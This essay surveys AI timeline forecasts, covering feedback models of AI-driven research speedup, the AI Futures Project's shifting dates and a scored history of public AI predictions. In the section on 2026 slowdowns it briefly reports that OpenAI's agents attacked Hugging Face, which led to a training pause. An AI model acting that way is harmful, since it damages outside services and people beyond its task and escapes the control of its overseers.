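An automated coder can write experiments quickly, but a company still needs chips to run them and someone to decide which are worth running. The second stage therefore concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In August, Lifland estimated that a company's best researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as its median researcher.

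This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. Its milestones are AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, then superintelligence.

The same feedback loop operates throughout. Better AI speeds up research, research raises software efficiency, and higher efficiency raises effective compute, which makes the next AI better. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much AI speeds up research compared with how much harder research gets as people use up the easier ideas.

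Suppose a company's first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling needs 2.1 times as much research as the one before. The company hires nobody and buys no chips. After each doubling, its better AI multiplies the company's monthly research by f, so the next doubling takes 2.1/f times as long as the last.

| Research per month multiplied by | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
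|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 2.1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.75 | 12 months | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |

The acceleration sustains itself when f is 3, but progress slows down when f is 1.75, even though AI shortens the second doubling from 25 months to 14. Evidence that AI makes research much faster is therefore not enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

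Suppose the company with an f of 1.75 also adds enough staff and chips to do 1.5 times as much research after each doubling. Its research then grows by a factor of 2.6 each time, and every doubling takes a fifth less time than the last. To outsiders this would look much like self-sustaining acceleration, but it would end when the company's budget stopped growing.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same comparison with a "recursive reproduction number". When this number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1.

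The table's first and last rows match the group's older and newer models. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste were improving. Successive doublings took less time in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% the time shrank at least as quickly as in the older model. More chips and better coding also speed up progress, so the full model can accelerate even when better taste alone would not be enough.

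### An estimate of the feedback's strength

Cunningham is an economist at METR, and eight other economists worked with him on the paper. They tried to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition, in simplified notation, is

r × s × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Both have roughly tripled each year, so comparing their growth rates gives an r of about 1. The value of c, about 6.5, comes from studies of how ability rises with computing power, and means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. The proportional gain in research productivity from each extra ECI point is s.

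With these values, s must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that s has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over the 14 points the best models gain in a year, 9% compounds to a factor of 3.3 and 15% to a factor of 7.

The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6. With feedback of this strength, a lasting 1% increase in a company's staff and chips would eventually raise software efficiency by about 2.4% instead of 1%. But without further increases in staff and chips, the effect would fade.

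This result depends heavily on the growth rates used. The paper lists estimates of efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year, and using that figure makes r about 2.1 and the product 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If instead efficiency tripled each year while research effort grew tenfold, which could happen if spending on agents is growing very fast, the product falls below 0.3. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. In a research note on METR's website (METR, 2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They also think s has been rising.

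Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with 1.7 times on the economists' central figures.

Even strong feedback may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of the original amount. Making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5%, and no improvement to that process can cut it below 50%. Progress would be very fast at first and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

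AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as fast at most other work. Research inside AI companies would then accelerate while the wider economy changed much less. Revenue could create a second feedback loop, in which a company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and trains still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their estimate because it works more slowly, though in principle it could sustain an acceleration that better software alone could not.

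### How the forecasters' dates moved

The next table tracks the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which combine the models with the forecasters' judgement. Dates without a stated probability are medians. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an automated coder.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 2030 |
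| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 |
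| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% by the end of 2027 |

The delay in December 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's median settings, its date for a superhuman coder moved five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. The older model had left out the tendency of research to get harder, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before full automation. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, including the need for chips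 to run experiments added another, and other changes in settings added the rest. Lifland's own forecast moved less because he already distrusted the old model and had forecast 2030 when it gave December 2028.

By the group's own account, power shortages, slow construction of data centres and limited chip supply explain less than half of the five-year delay in its forecast. Press coverage could give a different impression, as when 一色 (Isshiki), who edits a Japanese technology site, attributed the later dates to the new model's treatment of these limits.

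The dates then moved earlier because AI improved faster than the forecasters had expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's revised tasks and new models' results. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

In August, Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. The August forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. Before then, the group had been unclear about this and its members had made different assumptions, so the earlier rows aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.

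### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic caused the largest change in forecasts of 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

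If the acceleration is again the square root of the gain in researchers' productivity, a 1.7-fold acceleration means researchers are about 2.9 times as productive. Kokotajlo's August estimate for coding alone was 2.

The forecasters made several simple extrapolations and compared them with their full model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
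| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

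The update gives two dates for research taste, one that accounts for uncertainty about the model's settings and one that doesn't, because this choice shifts the date by two months. The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on whether AI was already helping noticeably a year ago. Projections based on research taste, automation levels and reported productivity all leave out any further speed-up from automation, which makes them conservative in that respect. But staff may exaggerate their own productivity gains, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

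Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His simpler toy model gives about a year to superintelligence if there is a "software-only singularity", in which software improvements make each doubling faster than the last with no added chips.

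Such a short time is possible for the same reason that a series of ever-shorter doublings of the time horizon could finish in 16 months. Davidson's date doesn't include a probability that the feedback is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues and Naam disagree with the fastest forecasts about whether it is.

The update considers wrong settings and flaws in the model's structure as possible explanations for the missed forecast, but reaches no firm conclusion. The first explanation it lists concerns coding by AI already close to the automated-coder threshold. Until the forecasters know the cause, they can't tell whether the same error affects the model's dates for 2027.

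### How much the new dates depend on

The six methods in the table give results that agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Most of them use data from one company, Anthropic, and METR's heavily redacted report influenced the authors more than any other source. At the low end of METR's range, AI-driven acceleration would be only about 1.2 times.

Keeping only the simulations that match METR's result also treats that result as correct. Suppose METR would report an acceleration this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the August model would have started at 4% and would now give the acceleration a 25% chance of being real. Someone who had more doubts about the model and started at 20% would now be at 67%. The forecasters had always said that they didn't fully trust their model, so it was reasonable for them to change their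 estimate a lot. But a reader who finds METR's evidence weaker than they do should change theirs less.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he thinks people should have moved months earlier. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility.

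The assumed shape of the growth curve can affect a forecast as much as any measurement. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's model gave 2029 for an automated coder if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and 2034 if all doublings were equally hard. With equally hard doublings and a faster doubling time of four months, it gave 2030. Kokotajlo defends the assumption of easier doublings with the theoretical argument that the horizon must at some point become infinite. That is a reason to expect doublings to become easier eventually, but no reason to expect this before 2030. Part of the group's reply in August was to give more weight to coding uplift, for which the shape of the curve matters less.

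Computing power is another possible limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used most of the rest. The total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of AI researchers grew tenfold in a year and a company's chips only 3.3-fold, each researcher would have about a third as much computing power for experiments as before.

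The December model already includes this limit, and the forecasters argue that better research taste lets researchers learn more from each experiment. Lifland says a company with a vast number of AI researchers could also switch to research that needs fewer chips. He thinks a shortage of data, which the model doesn't treat separately, would probably delay automation a little. His reply about chips is plausible, but nobody has yet run a research organisation with almost free labour and scarce chips.

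The November dates are also in tension with Naam's finding that agents' performance on real work falls far behind the path in *AI 2027*. Both could be right, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 depends on the acceleration also extending to the vaguer parts of research.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The forecast for 2027 applies only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the update doesn't specify how large a slowdown would have to be. For example, if a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Arrival in 2027 then goes from likely to slightly less likely than not. The forecasters also urge companies to pause or pace development,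 and a substantial slowdown of that kind would make their forecast impossible to score.

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the restart date for its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. In late September the Associated Press reported a wider pause in training OpenAI's latest models, which the company said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations.

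A two-week pause delays a milestone by about two weeks, or less if researchers use the time to prepare their next experiments. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled is for October, after the company's pause in August, so that pause didn't stop the acceleration. If companies worked at half speed for a year, a milestone would arrive about six months later, which would move many of the dates in the November table into 2028.

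OpenAI appears to have at least partly ended its wider pause. The blog post *2027* dates the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, and OpenAI released the model that month. Some restrictions may remain, since the September pause also covered evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in late October that he expected AI to further speed up the company's model development over the next twelve months. As of late November, the companies' pauses had been too short or too narrow to count as the substantial slowdown that would void the forecast, though a government or an agreement between companies could still impose one.

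## Public predictions by researchers, executives and critics

The AI Futures Project publishes its assumptions, so readers can work out why a predicted date changed. Most public predictions, however, are a sentence or two from an interview, speech or blog post, and the speakers rarely explain how they chose the date.

Even people who give a measure and a deadline for a prediction seldom specify how widely it applies. "AI is writing 90% of the code" could describe a single company or every programmer in the world, and it could be true on one reading and false on the other.

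### Early predictions and their disputed wording

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date the sentence to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Machines were nowhere near this capable in 1980 or 1985.

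Writers usually quote only Simon's failed claim about what machines would be able to do, but he also argued that people would keep working. His argument relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose a machine can write 100 letters or mend 2 engines in a day, while a person can write 10 letters or mend 1 engine. The machine is better at both, but mending an engine means 50 fewer letters from the machine and only 10 fewer from the person. The person should therefore mend the engines. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on meeting face to face.

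Herbert Simon predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk.

The most famous forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may not be his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and reportedly wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser finds good reasons to distrust the article. Its writer, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could travel about the moon for months without guidance when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

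Minsky later recalled that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, whose forecast ranged from four to four hundred years. The earliest record of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so he may have been remembering a later opinion. In 1967 he had written, more optimistically, that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

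In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider described a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group that didn't expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". That range was so wide that almost no date could have proved him wrong, but his division of labour is close to OpenAI's account of its researchers and agents in 2026.

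### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be 10 years".

*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% over that decade. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster to produce. CNN's *This job has become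 the ultimate case study* reports an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about analysing images. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, also separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI would take over reading scans, but whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists also depended on regulation, insurers and the rest of the job. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.

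Even the narrower prediction has only partly come true. Most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans discusses, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. AI does well at some of these tasks, which supports the weakest reading of Hinton's words, but he was wrong in the sense that mattered to medical students. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so a student who began when Hinton spoke would have finished around his first deadline and found plenty of work. In The New Republic's article, a trainee doctor reports knowing at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

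Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. A dead canary may have died of something else, but a live one means the air is safe, so he treats radiologists' prosperity as a reason to expect less displacement in other jobs. This inference is too strong, because America's public health insurers, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and few office jobs have that protection. Narrow image models are also poor evidence about general agents that can switch between tasks.

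Elon Musk's forecasts of driverless Teslas failed. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said he was very confident that Tesla would have robotaxis in 2020, and he spoke of a million cars equipped to operate as robotaxis. In July 2025 he said that Tesla's service would probably reach half of the US population by the end of that year. By then Tesla had opened a small service in Austin with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began carrying some passengers without an employee in the car.

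Yet Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, in some suburbs of Phoenix. Musk would have been right if he had predicted only that some company would offer driverless rides that year. By early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, but in only six metropolitan areas. Expanding that far from a service that worked in one place took over five years, a delay that forecasts based on what a system can do tend to leave out.

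### Recent claims by company leaders

The table gives verdicts as of late November 2026 on seven recent claims, first as statements about one company and then as statements about the whole economy.

| Claim | Due | One company | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Plausibly true at some software companies | Not visible |
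| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Disputed | False |
| Zuckerberg: AI works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | It could write code but not do the whole job | False |
| Zuckerberg: AI writes most code for Meta's own agent projects | April to October 2026 | Depends on Meta's records | Not claimed |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | Not claimed |
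| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not claimed | Open |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open | Not claimed |

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The words "may" and "first" make this hard to refute. One software company that set out to double its engineers' output was already seeing gains by then, so the prediction was met if gains at a few firms count. There was little effect across the wider economy. In October 2025 the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, still finds no large effect on GDP or employment a year later.

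Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The blogger jessicata, who collects and judges AI predictions every year, marked the 90% claim "false in the relevant sense". She finds counting all lines of code uninteresting, because anyone can write a short program that generates huge numbers of lines. She prefers to count code merged at big technology companies, and she expected that AI had written less than 90% of that by September 2025.

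A reader replied that Amodei had been talking about jobs, so he probably meant 90% of economically useful code. The two also discussed whether testing the prediction at Anthropic favors it. Anthropic's engineers have strong reason to use Claude, but they do more original work than engineers at firms that mostly write small variations on standard programs, where AI may write a larger share of the code.

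In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction of 90% AI-written code had come true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Anthropic later reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026. This does not settle whether he was right, although a company at 90% would probably have published the higher number. It is evidence against the prediction of "essentially all" code within twelve months. For the economy as a whole, the best clue is Claude Code's 4% share of changes on GitHub in early 2026. To reach 90%, other tools and untraced use would have had to add over 20 times as much, which is implausible.

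Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could act as a mid-level engineer. In another interview that spring, he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own coding and research agents, and said he didn't mean autocomplete. At the end of 2025 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, while a mid-level engineer manages projects that last for weeks. In July 2026 Zuckerberg acknowledged that agents had advanced more slowly than expected. The slower progress counts against his prediction about engineers more than his prediction about code, because AI can write most of a team's code while people still plan, test and correct it.

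OpenAI's research targets began as part forecast and part plan. In an October 2025 livestream quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman said OpenAI thought it was "plausible" that it would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also wrote that the company might totally fail. Both targets concern only OpenAI, so evidence from other employers can't refute them.

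Whether OpenAI met the 2026 target depends on how "intern" is defined. The company's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, which is consistent with its report that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of its agents' output. The definition doesn't require the AI to learn the job over a few months and need less direction by the end, as a human intern is supposed to.

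OpenAI's 2028 target of a "legitimate" AI researcher could lead to a larger dispute over whether it has been met. OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Such a researcher would presumably have to do some of the deciding. But OpenAI describes its goal as a system that works under human supervision, so the company could announce success with a system that many outside researchers would still call an assistant.

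In his best-known warning, Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. He has since argued, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. The warning covered the whole economy, so examples from single firms can't confirm it. Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, but a company may prefer that explanation to admitting that it hired too many. Beginners make up a shrinking share of new hires at top technology companies, which is consistent with the warning, but this evidence covers only one industry.

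The word "could" also leaves out a probability. jessicata's collection includes a more precise statement by Guive Assadi, who gave less than a 30% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% for any six-month period in the next five years. Someone who put the chance at 25% could agree with both Amodei and Assadi, although the two sound like opponents.

### Sceptics by the same rule

Predictions about what AI won't do also depend on their scope, but they require different evidence. One working system is enough to refute a claim that no system could do something, while researchers need data from thousands of firms to confirm that AI writes most of an economy's code.

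Gary Marcus has a mixed record. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. jessicata judged him correct, though a reader thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do one of the harder tasks, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from ordinary instructions.

Marcus did worse on mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. Todd dates the forecast to July and reports that Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Formally validating the Navier–Stokes result could take several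 years.

On a strict reading, Schmidt was about two months too early, and mathematicians also choose questions and build theories as well as solving problems. But "pure fantasy" implies a probability close to zero, which now looks like a much worse estimate than Schmidt's. Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was wrong by his own rule, though OpenAI announced its result only nine months after his deadline.

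Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He thought it would take about ten years to build an agent that a company could treat like an employee or an intern, partly because agents couldn't keep learning on the job or use a computer well enough. His forecast therefore runs until about 2035. In January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving most of it to agents. His earlier low opinion of coding agents was soon out of date, but this doesn't refute his forecast, since an agent can write code without being a good employee. Eleven months after the interview, OpenAI declared that it had a research intern, so part of the disagreement is about what "intern" means.

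Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued in January 2022 that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By 2023 OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly, though his reasoning about text may still hold for harder physical problems.

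LeCun gave a clearer deadline in January 2025, when he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. In late 2026 they were still the central component of the leading agents, but the forecast has three years left. Even in 2030 people may disagree about whether he was right, because developers already train these models on images and through trial and error as well as on text, and LeCun's supporters could argue that a later version is no longer a language model.

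The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his time in 1965. Muehlhauser considers the criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Read literally, his claims also cover every method researchers have invented since.

Other critics were wrong. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation between languages requires intuition and that computers can't have it. Millions of people now use machine translation, yet Taube's mistake is far less famous than Simon's.

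### Vague terms, interests and targets

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that forecasts of ten years or more are often too imprecise to judge for accuracy. The problem was already apparent at a 1961 panel discussion, where Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

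A prediction with a deadline is still hard to judge if the event is vague. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata marked this "mostly false" but found it difficult to evaluate, because AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. In 2025 Musk predicted digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI that is smarter than any human at anything, for that year or, failing that, "next year for sure". This definition makes the new claim easier to reject. As of late November 2026, its deadline is about five weeks away.

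Many of these speakers also have money at stake. Tesla sold customers a self-driving option years before its cars could drive themselves, and Musk's predicted dates helped justify the price. AI companies need investors to believe that large returns are coming. Amodei's warning about jobs may be sincere, but it also implies that his company's product could do an enormous amount of paid work. Critics have interests too. Marcus writes books and a newsletter about the failings of AI, and LeCun left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models.

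A forecaster's commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but the forecast may still be right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that company leaders were too optimistic in the past but predicted recent progress more accurately than most other groups. These leaders, like their staff, see unreleased systems, but they may have entered the industry because they were already optimistic.

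A target needs different treatment from a forecast. Managers may set a target they expect to miss half the time because it makes people work harder, so missing it doesn't mean they misjudged the odds. They can also make success more likely by moving staff and computing power to the project, or by choosing an easy definition. Altman called the research targets the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme. Meeting the 2026 target is therefore stronger evidence that the company can deliver what it concentrates on than that Altman can predict things he doesn't control, such as how many customers will let agents work alone.

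People are more likely to remember a confident forecast that failed than one that came true, which further distorts the record. For example, few people quote Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, alongside Hinton. Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's 50% time horizon passed eight hours in February 2026, so he was right if he meant the length of the tasks.

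Collections of predictions are biased because people who expect little change over the next year rarely announce it. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata judged, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were at least mostly wrong. Eight of the nine overestimated AI, while her own underestimated it. She warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect AI to be impressive soon.

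In Minsky's time, too, most of the field was probably less optimistic than its most quoted members. Muehlhauser reports that in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

### A collection of 95 predictions

One way to counter selective memory is to collect every prediction that can be found and treat them all alike. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 published statements about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint if forecasters gave a range and the date by which they saw a 50% chance, if they stated one.

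There are theoretical reasons to expect predictions of human-level AI to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI have neither advantage, because it has never happened before and they may retire before they learn the answer. Claims such as Amodei's about code are more useful by this standard, since he and his critics could start checking them against the evidence after six months.

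Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years from the date of the prediction, made in 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The mathematician I. J. Good made two predictions in this range. In 1962 he guessed that an explosive advance in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and in 1970 he put it at about 1994.

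Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support the theory.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each forecaster reached a date, and took "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert. Several people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted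 the correction, and Armstrong reanalysed the data by type of forecaster.

| Forecaster | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with people who had chosen to work on AGI the most optimistic. Armstrong still saw a preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but he called the data "incredibly sparse".

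The original study also compared the whole collection with 15 predictions that had already failed, and found that the time forecasters allowed for AI to arrive looked much the same in both. It concluded that newer predictions might contain the same errors. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failures could not include any forecast made since 1990 that allowed more than 22 years.

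The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser examined an edited version with 65 predictions and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection had links to the same circle of futurists. A search by people who knew machine-learning researchers better might have found different forecasts, though no search could include the views of people who never published a date.

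*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases in detail, including Dreyfus's criticism and Kurzweil's predictions from the 1990s. This allows a fairer reading of each argument, but famous predictions may not be representative of AI predictions in general.

Many of the collected predictions can't be scored yet. A prediction made in 2010 for the usual 16 to 25 years ahead falls due between 2026 and 2035, as do many current forecasts for AGI. Good was wrong both times he chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead, but people who did the same in 2010 may still be right.

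## Complete sets of forecasts scored against outcomes

Armstrong and Sotala could only study predictions that somebody had published, found and thought worth keeping. In a forecasting survey or tournament, the organisers fix the questions, wording and deadlines before anyone knows the answers. They then score every forecast, so dull forecasts count as much as quotable ones and failures can't be left out.

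Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 in December 2024. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that in earlier years she felt she had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated how useful AI would be, but she couldn't check because she had registered no clear predictions. Her forecasts for 2025 erred in the opposite direction, too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. She first recalled that she had missed on revenue because she misread the question, then realised that the misreading probably hadn't affected her number. Without a written record, she might well have misremembered both the forecast and the reason for it.

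Registration doesn't make the questions representative. Organisers favour things that are easy to measure, and benchmark scores are among the easiest.

### Scoring one probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for one that was certain and wrong.

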